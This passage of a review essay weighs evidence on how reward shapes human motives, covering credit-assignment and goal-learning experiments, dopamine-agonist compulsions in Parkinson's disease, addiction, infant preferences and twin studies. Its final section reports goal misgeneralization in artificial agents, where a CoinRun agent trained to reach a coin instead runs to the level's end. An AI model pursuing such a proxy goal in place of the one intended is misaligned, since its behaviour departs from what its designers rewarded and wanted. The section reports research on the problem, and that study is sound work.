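Credit can also spread between people whom a learner meets in quick succession. In *Prefrontal cortex state representations shape human credit assignment* (2023), Lamba, Nassar and FeldmanHall had 28 people play an investment game with four partners. On each trial, a participant received $10 and decided how much to invest with a partner. The game quadrupled the investment, and the partner returned up to half of the result. One partner reliably returned more than the participant had invested, one returned less, one returned about the same and one was unpredictable. The participants also played a gambling game with four slot machines whose payouts followed the same patterns as the partners' returns.

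People learned better about partners than about machines. On average, they invested more with the generous partner ($7.12) than with the equally generous machine ($6.43), and less with the stingy partner ($1.71) than with the stingy machine ($2.71). Lamba and colleagues fitted a model with a parameter for how precisely people assign credit, where 1 means that an outcome changes only the value of whoever caused it and 0 means that it changes all four values equally. The average was 0.74 for partners and 0.54 for machines. In the simplest version of such a model, an outcome that lowers one partner's value by 1 also lowers each other partner's value by 1 − 0.74 = 0.26, compared with 0.46 for machines.

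Losses spread more than gains did. Someone cheated by one partner may therefore become a little warier of the next, who did nothing wrong, while a kindness mostly increases trust in the person who did it.

Activity patterns in the prefrontal cortex distinguished partners from one another better than they distinguished machines, and people with more distinct patterns assigned credit more precisely. This is only a correlation, but Lamba and colleagues also cite studies in which people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex were more likely to credit rewards to irrelevant causes, so the region probably helps people assign credit precisely.

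The payoffs were identical, so the extra precision with partners came from something people brought to the experiment. This could be an inborn readiness to keep track of individuals or twenty years of practice. Either would help explain how a visitor comes to care about a particular friend and not about smiling people in general.

### Memory or a running estimate

All the standard models store past experience as a few value estimates. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, tested whether this is enough to predict people's choices. They started with a simple learning model, let neural networks learn almost any formula for its parts, and checked which parts they needed to predict choices in a large dataset. The successful models had flexible memories of past events, separate from any running prediction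 of reward.

Different sequences of rewards can produce the same estimate. Suppose a learner with a learning rate of 0.5 visits two cafés twice each, and both estimates start at 0. The first café gives rewards of 2 and then 0, so its estimate rises to 1 and falls to 0.5. The second gives 0 and then 1, so its estimate also ends at 0.5. A learner that kept only the estimates would have no preference, but someone who remembers the visits knows that the first café is getting worse and the second is getting better.

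Eckstein and colleagues conclude that their results call into question a class of popular models. The results are evidence against a simple version of the second link, in which reward only strengthens or weakens tendencies. They are consistent with the broader claim that past rewards shape later choices, because the memories being modeled are of a reward task. The results may also exaggerate the role of memory in ordinary life, since people can fairly easily remember the last few outcomes of a game but not every evening with a friend of ten years.

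Witkowski and colleagues also found that their participants combined the chance of getting each gift card with the number of points it was worth on that trial, rather than relying on stored values for the shapes. Stored values would have been useless because the points changed at random. The experiment therefore shows that people can do without stored values, but it doesn't show whether they usually do.

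### When a picture becomes a reward

Participants in most learning experiments earn money or points, which they valued before they arrived. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) instead labelled certain abstract images as goals, and participants had to learn which choices produced them. The images were fractals that people saw only once, according to the preprint, *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals* (2020).

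People learned from the images, though less well than from points. Brain scans showed reward-like signals in dopamine circuits when a goal image appeared. Conditioned reinforcement can't easily explain this, because it requires repeated pairing with a reward, and these images had never been paired with food, money or praise. Instead, activity in the prefrontal cortex seemed to contribute to the images' effect. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) replicated the behavioural finding and linked it to working memory, the ability to keep a few things in mind at once. People learned better from such goals when they could reduce them to a simpler rule.

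Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated goals from rewards by sometimes asking people to choose the worst option. Researchers usually ask for the best option, so the most rewarding option is also the right answer. In three behavioural studies and a brain-scanning study, how well an option fit the instruction explained choices and brain activity better than its reward did. Some of the brain activity that earlier studies attributed to reward may therefore have reflected success at the task. However, the researchers also found separate signals of expected reward, so the instruction had not replaced reward altogether.

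Results like these have encouraged a *goal-based* view of reward, which Juechems and Summerfield defended in 2019 and Molinaro and Collins in 2023. In this view, people get reward from achieving their current goals, which can be as sophisticated as proving a theorem or seeing their children do well. If so, the first link of the account is at best incomplete for adults, because the brain would produce reward for things that no inborn circuit was built to detect.

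One answer to where goals come from is that reward selects them, as it selects actions. In 2015, Cushman and Morris gave people a three-step decision task. Participants tended to pursue a goal that had been rewarded before, and took an efficient route to it, even when a different plan would have earned more overall.

Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, tested whether reward still improves performance after it stops. Eighty-six people watched clouds of moving, coloured shapes and reported the main colour, shape or direction, depending on a cue. For each person, correct answers were rewarded 85% of the time under one of these rules and 15% of the time under the other two. After a six-minute break, participants repeated the task, knowing that they could earn nothing. They were still more accurate with the frequently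 rewarded rule (the odds of a correct answer were 15% higher) and slightly faster. They were no worse at switching to the other rules, so the improvement wasn't a rigid habit.

In this experiment, reward strengthened something more abstract than a movement, since the same key meant different things under different rules. This supports the second link. But the participants never chose which rule to follow, so the experiment can't show that they came to want to follow it.

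It also doesn't remove the difficulty for the goal-based view. If achieving goals produces reward, then reward can't also give people their first goals. De Font-Reaulx (2026) describes this as a regress in the philosophy talk *Evidentialism about Reward*. Learning a new goal requires some standard of success, and in the goal-based view that standard is supposed to be a goal.

### Goals that promise a pleasant surprise

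Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, tries to stop the regress with a rule for choosing goals that any learner could apply to itself. The learner picks a goal and gets a reward of 1 for reaching it. Gershman proposes that it should choose goals by *expected prediction error*, the total surprise it can expect on the way. If it chose them by the reward they would bring, it would keep picking the nearest easy one.

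Most of this total cancels out, because each prediction error adds a value that the next one subtracts. What remains is

appeal of a goal = value of pursuing it − value the learner already expects

Suppose a pianist is choosing among three pieces. She can already play the first easily, so its value is 1 and she expects 1. The second is far too hard for her, so its value and her expectation are both 0. She could manage the third with some practice, so its value is 0.8, but so far she expects only 0.2. The appeal of each piece is its value minus her expectation, which gives 0, 0 and 0.6, so she picks the third. Once she has mastered it, her expectation rises to match its value and its appeal falls to 0.

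Several findings fit this. People prefer tasks on which they are improving to tasks that are very easy or very hard. In a gambling experiment, participants' moment-to-moment happiness depended strongly on recent prediction errors. Chu and Schulz put four- and five-year-olds in a room with pencils on the wall, some within reach and some that required a jump. Children told to fetch a pencil mostly took one within reach, but those told to make a game of it preferred to jump.

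The rule has more trouble with lasting attachments. A visitor who knows exactly how nice an evening with her friend will be should have no interest in another. Gershman allows for this by mixing the two quantities:

appeal = value − (1 − w) × value already expected

If w is 0.3 and the value is 1, the friend's appeal starts at 1, when the visitor expects nothing, and settles at 0.3. She then keeps coming back for the ordinary value of reaching a goal she already has, and no longer because of surprise. The theory therefore explains why people take up new projects better than it explains why they stay loyal to old ones.

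The theory also has some room to fit opposite results. People at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, often avoid the test for it, while pigeons will accept half as much food to find out sooner whether food is coming. Gershman explains the avoidance by expectations that are too high, and hypothesizes that the pigeons choose as they do because their expectations are too low. He lists as an open question whether the theory can make numerical predictions about which goals people choose.

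An inborn liking for doing better than expected would be an innate drive, though an unusual one because it isn't directed at any particular thing. Gershman's proposal could therefore add to the first link rather than replace it. Genes would supply both a list of things to want and a way of choosing goals.

### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx thinks the dispute rests on the false assumption that reward must be both a simple signal that updates what the learner has learned and the thing the learner is trying to get. Inborn signals are suitable for updating what the learner has learned. But if they were also what the learner was trying to get, science and love would only be means to setting them off, and the best life would be one of wireheading. Sophisticated goals are suitable things to pursue but are too complicated to serve as the learning signal.

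He therefore separates the two. A reward signal is evidence about how good something is, just as light on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. The brain uses the light to estimate distance, but people don't judge distances in order to have light on their retinas.

In his formal version, a hidden quantity fixes how good each outcome is, and the learner updates its beliefs about this quantity by Bayes' rule. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that evenings with a new acquaintance are worthwhile (worth 1) or not (worth 0). If they are worthwhile, she has an 80% chance of a warm feeling afterwards, and if not, 40%. After one warm feeling, the probability that they are worthwhile is

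0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67

Now suppose she learns that someone had slipped her a drug that always produces the feeling. She would then have had the warm feeling either way, so it isn't evidence and the probability stays at 0.5. A temporal-difference learner would have raised its estimate regardless of the drug. This is a neat explanation of why people can turn down wireheading. Unlike Turner's, it also covers people who have already tried the electrode, provided they know what it does and reason well about it.

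Reflection can also change the estimate directly. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a man who wants a doughnut reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less, before he has received any new reward.

The comparison with sight has a weakness. A person who doubts her eyes can touch the object, but it is less clear what she could check a feeling of reward against, other than more feelings or opinions that earlier feelings helped to form. De Font-Reaulx defines the hidden quantity by its role in the mind, as whatever regulates motivation, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes an estimate of it correct. This makes it hard to say what makes a signal misleading. He gives the example of a learner whose signal is set off by sugar, and notes that learning would never reach the right values, but the example relies on his stipulation that healthy eating is what matters for that learner.

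His view would also change the third link. He holds that nothing is simply an end or simply a means, because every motive tracks the same underlying quantity. The visitor's fondness for her friend would be a well-supported estimate of that quantity, and the friend would never turn from a means into an end.

### The reply from innate drives

A defender of innate drives can argue that a fractal signaled success without becoming rewarding in its own right. The participants were trying to do what the researcher had asked. Rigoli points out that people who follow instructions may want to feel capable, avoid boredom, comply, or win the experimenter's admiration. When they see the goal image, they learn that they succeeded, which could trigger an innate reward for competence or something like Byrnes's Approval Reward. Rigoli adds that no research has yet shown that people seek an outcome for its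 own sake because someone told them to.

This reply requires an inborn circuit to respond to "I did what I was asked", which is as abstract as the concepts that Turner thinks are inaccessible to genes. Byrnes's learned predictors could connect that concept to the circuit, or people could have a mechanism like the one a zebra finch uses to evaluate its own song. But if success at any task can trigger the reward, the innate drive sets few limits on what people can find rewarding, and the two sides disagree mainly about terminology.

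The goal-based explanation and explanations based on competence or approval make different predictions. To test them, an experimenter could tell people that the aim of a session is for a certain image to appear, by whatever means. On some trials, participants would be told beforehand that the computer was going to choose for them. A goal image on one of those trials would achieve the aim but reflect no skill and earn no approval. If it still produced the usual reward-like brain signal, that would favour the goal-based explanation. If the signal disappeared, competence or approval would be the better explanation. The experimenter could separate those two by telling some participants that nobody would ever see their results.

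The evidential view needs another test. Suppose an experimenter used harmless brain stimulation to make people feel good whenever they picked one of two options, then told them about the stimulation and promised that it would continue. People who wanted the feeling would have no reason to change their choice, but people who had treated it as a sign that the option was good should lose interest at once, even though no trial had disappointed them.

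### Wanting what others want

Children also pick up wants from people who give them no instructions. Rigoli calls this kind of imitation, which needs no pairing with reward, *imitative incentive learning*. If it happens, the second link can't fully explain how people acquire ends.

Most of the evidence allows other explanations. In one experiment, people made choices about money on behalf of a partner and afterwards made choices more like the partner's, but the partner's feedback had also expressed approval or disapproval of their choices. In another, participants came to favour a symbol they had watched someone else pick. The symbols led to money, so participants may have concluded that the other person knew which one paid. In a third, reading about someone who was keen to earn money made people work harder for money, but only if they already cared about it.

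The best experiment Rigoli found is by Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008), with children aged three to five. The children first did a task in which each correct answer earned a plastic disc. The discs made no difference to how well they did. Next, they watched other children receive discs for work that was hidden from view. When the first group then did another task for discs, their performance improved. Nobody had rewarded them for anything while they watched, and the discs had never led to anything they liked. Rigoli concludes that the discs had become ends in themselves.

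That conclusion goes a little too far. A child who sees other children getting discs might reasonably guess that discs are useful for something, such as swapping for sweets later. The child might also want to be like the others, or not to be left out, which would make the disc a means to an inborn social reward. Rigoli accepts a similar doubt about an older study, in which children worked for a signal after watching others receive it along with a reward. He says that only a devaluation test could settle that case, and the disc study needs one too. An experimenter could show the children that discs can't be exchanged for anything, and then see whether they still try to earn more when no other child or adult would know.

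If copying does create ends, it could spread them much faster than reward can. A teenager could take up a friend's devotion to chess or a political cause in one afternoon. Reward might still determine whom the teenager copies and whether the interest lasts through the first dull month.

### Small stakes and adult volunteers

The rewards in these experiments were small. A correct answer in Ballard and colleagues' study could earn 50 cents, and participants in the gift-card study received the card from only one randomly chosen trial. The effect of reward that Ballard and colleagues found persisted through a six-minute break and 192 further trials, which is long for a laboratory task but much shorter than a motive lasts.

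The volunteers were also mostly adults, with a median age of 20 in Ballard and colleagues' study. They already wanted money, good scores and the approval of strangers in charge. These motives made the points and pictures work as rewards in the experiments, but they are among the motives that the hypothesis has to explain.

Researchers also removed much of the difficulty of assigning credit. In the gift-card study, they told participants whether an outcome came from their latest choice or the one before. People don't get this information when a friendship cools or a career goes well.

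Observing people come to value something new for its own sake would take a longer experiment. Researchers could randomly assign beginners in a choir to receive warm or neutral feedback for several months, then stop the feedback. A year later, they could record who still sang at home with no concert coming up and nobody listening.

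## Clinical, developmental and twin evidence

A standard treatment for Parkinson's disease comes close to an experiment that no ethics committee would approve, in which researchers alter volunteers' reward signals for years to see what they come to want. The disease kills neurons that make dopamine, which leaves movement slow and stiff. Doctors prescribe levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or *dopamine agonists*, drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors. Some patients who take agonists start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

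### Compulsions under dopamine agonists

Daniel Weintraub and colleagues interviewed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada and published the results in 2010. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, they picked patients at random from those attending clinics, with support from a drug manufacturer. MDedge reported these figures from their conference presentation:

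| Current compulsion | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |
| Shopping | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

A survey like this covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether the drug or the compulsion came first. *Data from: Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, 2019) describes a French study that followed 411 patients for up to five years. Among those with no compulsion at the start, the five-year incidence was 52% for patients who had ever taken an agonist and 12% for those who never had. The risk rose with the agonist dose and the length of treatment, but wasn't strongly linked to levodopa. The 12% is a rough figure because only 4 of the 94 new cases were in people who had never taken an agonist, as MDedge's *Impulse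 control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought* points out.

Patients also hide these problems. In a Swiss study, relatives reported compulsive sexual behaviour in 55% of patients, while only 17% of patients reported it themselves (cited in Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment*).

The American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018) notes that doctors prescribe agonists more often to younger patients, who are more prone to compulsions anyway. The evidence is mostly against the disease itself causing compulsions. *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients* reviews a study in which 18 of 103 untreated patients screened positive for a compulsion, a rate similar to that in healthy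 people, and none met the formal criteria for a disorder.

Dopaminergic drugs have similar effects in people and animals without Parkinson's. In *The Effect of Dopaminergic Medication on Impulse Control and Compulsive Behaviour*, Wolfschlag, Espa and colleagues (2026) report compulsions in 7–40% of patients treated for restless legs and 7–61% of those treated for pituitary disorders. They also describe rats that came to prefer uncertain bets when given the dopamine agonist ropinirole, whether or not researchers had first damaged their dopamine neurons.

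Random assignment would remove the remaining doubt about whether dopamine agonists cause impulse control disorders in people. *Pramipexole augmentation for the acute phase of treatment-resistant, unipolar depression* (2025) compared pramipexole, a dopamine agonist, with a placebo over 48 weeks in people with depression. The Medicine Maker reports only two cases of impulse control disorder. But the trial excluded anyone with a history of such disorders, according to South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *PAX-D*, so it provides little evidence about the people most at risk.

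### What the drugs change

One explanation is that agonists distort learning from bad outcomes. Dopamine normally dips when a bet loses, but a drug that keeps stimulating the receptors could mask the dip. Kelly, Baig and colleagues (2020) report in *The spectrum of impulse control behaviours in Parkinson's disease* that medicated patients learn more from good outcomes and less from bad ones, while unmedicated patients do the opposite.

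A small calculation can show how much this could matter. Suppose a bet wins 8 on a tenth of tries and loses 1 on the rest, so that it loses 0.1 on average. A gambler who learns equally from both kinds of error ends up with an estimate of −0.1 and has a reason to stop. Now suppose the drug halves learning from negative errors. The estimate V stops moving, on average, when the upward and downward corrections balance:

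0.1 × (8 − V) = ½ × 0.9 × (V + 1)

This gives V ≈ 0.64. The gambler now values a losing bet, and more gambling won't correct the mistake.

The drugs might instead strengthen patients' attraction to things they already value, as a shortage of salt made the salt lever attractive to rats without any new learning. Agonists leave the body within days, so a compulsion that depended only on this effect should fade about as fast once treatment stops, while a learned one could last until experience corrected it. In the French study, 30 patients with compulsions stopped taking agonists, and half of them were free of the problem after a year. This slow recovery suggests that something learned outlasted the drug, though most Parkinson's patients go on taking other dopamine drugs, which could prolong the problem.

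In a separate study, *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, 54% of the affected patients still had compulsions after an average of 4.4 years. This is weaker evidence for lasting motives than it seems, because doctors considered withdrawing the agonist in only 19% of them.

On either explanation, a chemical change in the reward system gave people strong motives to play roulette or shop for shoes, and most of these motives weakened after the change was reversed. This fits the second link of the account, that reward strengthens whatever credit assignment picks out, and Byrnes's claim that desires fade when nothing maintains them. But the patients are mostly older adults, and their drug treatment may affect self-control as well as desire. These studies would not distinguish a patient who has acquired a new passion for betting from one who always enjoyed it and has lost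 the ability to stop.

### Why one patient gambles and another shops

The same drug leads one patient to gamble compulsively and another to shop compulsively, and researchers know little about why. Men are more prone to compulsive gambling and sexual behaviour, and women to compulsive shopping and eating. Kelly and colleagues cite evidence that gambling and shopping are associated with novelty seeking, and that patients with compulsive sexual behaviour do worse on a test of inhibition than those who gamble or binge-eat.

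In *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, those with compulsions were more likely to have had compulsions earlier and to have been impulsive before the disease. Some brain differences are also present before patients take any drug. Kelly and colleagues describe patients whose lower striatum already had fewer dopamine transporters, which clear dopamine after its release.

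A reinforcement learning account would predict that the drug strengthens whatever a person already does and finds rewarding, so someone who has never placed a bet would have no gambling habit to strengthen. The sex differences fit this prediction, but they would also fit inborn differences in what men and women find rewarding. A better test would record how patients spend their time and money before treatment and check whether those habits predict the type of compulsion better than sex and personality do.

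### Wanting more and liking less

Many people with addictions crave a drug that they say they no longer enjoy. Since 1993, Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have explained this by *incentive sensitization*, a theory they reviewed in 2025. Repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to the drug and anything associated with it, so the person wants the drug more and more. Pleasure depends on other circuits, which don't become more sensitive in the same way. In Rigoli's summary of the theory, wanting and liking usually go together but diverge dramatically in advanced addiction.

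*Wanting* here means attraction to a cue, which can be unconscious. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders*, distinguish it from consciously expecting pleasure, and connect immediate pleasure more closely with the brain's opioids than with dopamine. The best evidence that wanting and pleasure are separate comes from rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine won't seek food and would starve without a feeding tube, but they still lick their lips when sugar touches their tongues.

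A rival explanation needs only the standard learning rule. In 2004, David Redish proposed that an addictive drug adds a fixed amount to the prediction error, however well the user predicts its effects. Sugar produces no further learning once the learner expects it. But if a drug always adds 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.5, the drug's value keeps rising by at least 0.1 with every dose.

Redish's model implies that a fully expected drug can't block learning about a new cue, because some prediction error always remains. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in 2007, and the rats showed normal blocking. At least in that experiment, cocaine doesn't seem to have produced a permanent prediction error. Incentive sensitization avoids this problem because it changes how strongly a cue motivates the animal, which can happen even when the cue predicts the drug accurately.

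Addiction bears on the dispute over whether people pursue reward because it is good evidence for Turner's suspicion that pleasure and the reward prediction error are different things. If a signal can build a powerful motive without feeling good, then what people enjoy is a poor guide to what is training them. Someone can also come to want a thing for neither its pleasure nor its usefulness. In this respect, craving resembles the behavior of the rats that kept working for a light after the sugar it predicted had made them sick.

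But clinical observation can't separate wanting from other reasons to take a drug, such as habit and the relief of withdrawal, which Zou and colleagues also list. A smoker who lights up without enjoying it may want the cigarette, be acting out of habit or be relieving withdrawal, and all of these get stronger over the same years. People who become addicted may also have differed from others before their first dose.

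### What infants look at

Adults have had decades to learn from reward, so researchers looking for inborn detectors often study infants. In 1991, Mark Johnson and colleagues moved simple drawings in front of babies less than about an hour old. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a face than the same features scrambled. Babies this young have had almost no time to learn that faces bring milk or warmth, so some preference for face-like patterns is probably inborn.

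The innate preference for faces may be crude. In 2004, Viola Macchi Cassia and colleagues found that newborns a few days old were just as interested in a scrambled face as in a real one if the scrambled face had more features in its upper half. A preference for top-heavy patterns would still lead a baby to faces in an ordinary nursery. Such a preference is about as simple as the cute-face detector that Turner's argument allows.

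Studies of monkeys reared without seeing faces conflict on how much an interest in faces depends on experience. Yoichi Sugita reported in 2008 that such monkeys preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects the first time they were shown both. Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported in 2017 that their monkeys looked more at hands than at faces, and had not developed the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces. These monkeys had seen hands while being fed and played with, so their preference looks learned.

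A newborn who follows a face has a circuit that directs attention, and that circuit may or may not also issue a reward signal. Even if it doesn't, attention could lead the newborn's brain to give the face more credit than the lampshade beside it when something good happens.

### Helpers and hinderers

Some researchers have claimed that infants prefer good behaviour as well as faces. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up, and another pushed it down. When the babies could reach for one of the two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. If this preference were inborn, it would mean that genes can attach value to something as abstract as helping.

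Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed results, so 37 laboratories on five continents ran the experiment together. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues published the findings in 2025. Of the 1,018 infants tested, aged between 5½ and 10½ months, 567 provided usable data. In the social version, 49% chose the helper. In a version where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from the 50% expected from guessing, or from the other.

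The new study is far larger and fixed its methods in advance, so its result should count for much more. It removes what had been the most striking evidence for an inborn moral preference, but it doesn't show that infants lack social motives. The preference might appear later or need a more lifelike scene, and Byrnes's proposed circuit wouldn't require babies to judge a quarrel between strangers.

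Rigoli still counts some social motives as innate because very young children in every culture studied seek closeness and cooperate with adults without prompting. This rules out explanations that depend on one culture's habits. But adults everywhere feed and comfort children for a year or more before those children can cooperate, so a motive's early appearance alone can't show whether it is inborn or learned by nearly all children.

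### Miller's objection from twin studies

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2022 that behaviour genetics contradicts shard theory. In his view, the theory revives the idea of the mind as a blank slate with a few simple reflexes. Researchers have found genetic influence on nearly every reliably measurable psychological difference between people. Miller's examples include food preferences, religious belief, vegetarianism, sensitivity to injustice and obedience to traditional authority.

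*Heritability* is the share of the differences between people in a particular population that goes with differences in their genes. Twin studies estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary. If A is the share due to genes and C the share due to growing up in the same home, the simplest model is

similarity of identical twins = A + C

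similarity of fraternal twins = ½A + C

Researchers estimate A, the share of variation attributed to genes, by doubling the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations. C, the share attributed to the environment the twins have in common, is the identical-twin correlation minus A. Suppose the importance people attach to tradition correlates at 0.5 in identical twins and 0.3 in fraternal twins. Then A is 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4, and C is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The remaining 0.5 covers experiences the twins didn't share and measurement error.

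The largest meta-analysis of twin studies, which Tinca Polderman and colleagues published in 2015, covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, with some pairs counted in more than one study. Average heritability was 49%. Shared upbringing accounted for about 17% of the variation on average, but a model without it fitted the data for 69% of the traits. Another 2015 meta-analysis, of 134 personality studies, estimated heritability at about 40%, and Miller gives the same figure for political values.

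These estimates depend on the type of study. In the personality meta-analysis, twin studies gave an estimate of 47%, while studies of families and adopted children gave 22%. Identical twins may resemble each other partly because people treat them more alike, or because some genes have effects only in particular combinations, which identical twins always share and other relatives rarely do. When parents have similar politics, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, which leads twin studies to underestimate the influence of genes and overestimate that of upbringing.

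Miller adds that heritability often grows with age. For intelligence it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and for helpful behaviour it rises between the ages of two and seven. He argues that if genes only set up a few reward circuits before birth and experience shaped everything else, genetic influence should shrink as experience accumulates.

Miller also disputes Turner's claim that genes can't access learned concepts. He argues that genes build hearts and retinas without inspecting a finished one, so they needn't scan a brain to build a value into it. This misses part of Turner's argument, because a heart forms in the same place in everyone and a learned concept may not. Miller's stronger evidence is brain scans that show genetic influence on wiring throughout the cortex. However, these studies mostly measure large-scale connections and insulation, which shard theory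 already allows genes to shape. They can't show whether the fine local connections start out random.

### Can genes work through reward?

A defender of shard theory can accept all the figures and reply that genes influence values through the learning process. Genes could make some drives stronger than others, speed up learning from praise or punishment, and lead people to choose different surroundings. Rigoli also expects innate rewards to vary in strength from person to person.

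This reply can explain why heritability rises. Suppose two girls differ by 20% in how rewarding they find other people's company, and a motive's strength equals the size of each reward times the number of occasions. While their parents arrange their days, both get 10 occasions a month, and their sociability differs by 20%. Once they choose their own company, the more sociable girl might seek it 20% more often. Her motive would then be 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times as strong, a difference of 44%. Reward produced the whole difference without any change in the girls' genes, but the larger difference would count as genetic in a twin study.

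Religion provides a more direct test. Twin studies have found that adults' religiosity is partly heritable, while their denomination depends almost entirely on upbringing. This is roughly what one would expect if genes affected how rewarding people find ritual, belonging or certainty, and experience determined which denomination provided them.

Parkinson's disease is another case, because patients respond very differently to the same drug. Kelly and colleagues cite an estimate that the risk of compulsions under treatment is 57% heritable, although the study behind it used only a screening questionnaire. The reply predicts that genes for dopamine receptors should account for part of this risk, but studies of those genes have produced contradictory results.

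The reply explains the small effect of shared upbringing less well. Parents give children many of their rewards, and siblings share parents. Shard theory attributes obedience to years of reward from parents and teachers, so children of strict parents should grow up more obedient than other children, whatever their genes. But Miller lists obedience to authority as a heritable value, and growing up in the same home seems to explain little of the variation in most adult traits.

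Defenders could say that parents reward each child differently, that friends matter more, or that the order of experiences changes what gets credit for a reward. These explanations are possible, but twin studies can't confirm any of them because they group such influences with measurement error. If genes can act through any drive, learning rate or choice of surroundings, the defenders' account also fits almost any heritability figure. To test it, researchers would have to measure infants' reactions to praise, novelty and comfort, and check whether those reactions account for the genetic influence on the same people's values at age 30. If they didn't, Miller's objection would be much stronger.

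Miller's heritability figures measure differences between people, so they don't show whether traits that everyone shares are innate. Nearly everyone is born with two eyes because of their genes, yet the heritability of the number of eyes is close to zero. Love of one's children could likewise show no heritability even if it were entirely inborn, and it could show a good deal even if it were entirely learned.

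### Do values last without reward?

Personality becomes more stable with age. In 2000, Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 studies that measured the same people more than once. Over gaps of about seven years, people's scores correlated at 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at around 30 and 0.74 between 50 and 70. These correlations measure how well people keep their rank, so they would stay high even if everyone became more cautious. Studies of personal values, such as the importance of achievement or tradition, also find considerable stability in adulthood and more change before it.

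Shard theory predicts that motives will be stable because established motives lead people to reject plans that would weaken those motives. Byrnes's account can also explain this stability, as long as the rewards continue. To distinguish the two accounts, researchers need to study people whose rewards have changed.

In 2005, Laura Koenig and colleagues asked adult male twins how religious they were and how religious they had been as boys. Shared upbringing explained 56% of the differences in religiousness in childhood but only 18% in adulthood, while heritability rose from 12% to 44%. Much of what parents had instilled seems to have faded after they stopped enforcing it, as Byrnes would expect. But the childhood figures relied on memory, and some boys may have gone to church only because they had to, without ever valuing religion.

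Values can also outlast the place where people acquired them. In the 1930s, Theodore Newcomb studied students at Bennington College in Vermont. Most came from conservative families and became more liberal among liberal teachers and classmates. When he studied them again in the 1960s, most of the women were still liberal. They had also tended to marry liberal men and make liberal friends, so they had continued to receive approval for their views. This approval may have sustained their values, or they may have chosen liberal husbands and friends because of values that would have lasted anyway.

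Some Parkinson's patients have an electrode implanted to relieve their movement symptoms, which lets doctors sharply reduce the drugs that stimulate their dopamine system. In 2010, Stéphane Thobois and colleagues reported that 34 of 63 such patients became apathetic, on average about five months later. In a later trial, a dopamine agonist relieved this apathy better than a placebo.

The delay looks like the gradual fading of unrewarded desires, but slow changes in the dopamine receptors could produce it too. Apathy also affects nearly everything at once. A man who stops visiting his grandchildren may have stopped caring about them, or he may just be unable to get himself to go. His recovery could help show which. If he wanted to see them again as soon as the drug took effect, before any new visit had gone well, his attachment would have survived months without its usual reward.

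## Experiments with artificial agents

Researchers can choose every reward an artificial agent receives, retrain it from the start with one thing changed, and examine the network inside it afterwards. Doing the first two with children would be unethical, and the tools for the third do not yet exist. The agents are much simpler than people, but when one does something strange, researchers know every reward it has received.

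### The coin and the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known experiment. The researchers trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any. In the training levels, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. After 200 million training steps on 100,000 levels, the agent reached the coin reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level.

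This is *goal misgeneralization*. The agent kept its skills in the new situation but used them to pursue something that had only been correlated with reward in training.

The coin and the end of the level had always appeared together in training, like the friend and her dog. In the simplest policy-gradient calculation, two such features get equal credit, but here the end of the level got almost all of it. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, repeated the training, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A program that ignored the coin and cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

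Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn whichever goal is easier to learn, for example because it depends on simpler features. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its rewards had favoured colour and shape equally, so its preference for colour must have come from the network or the way it learned.

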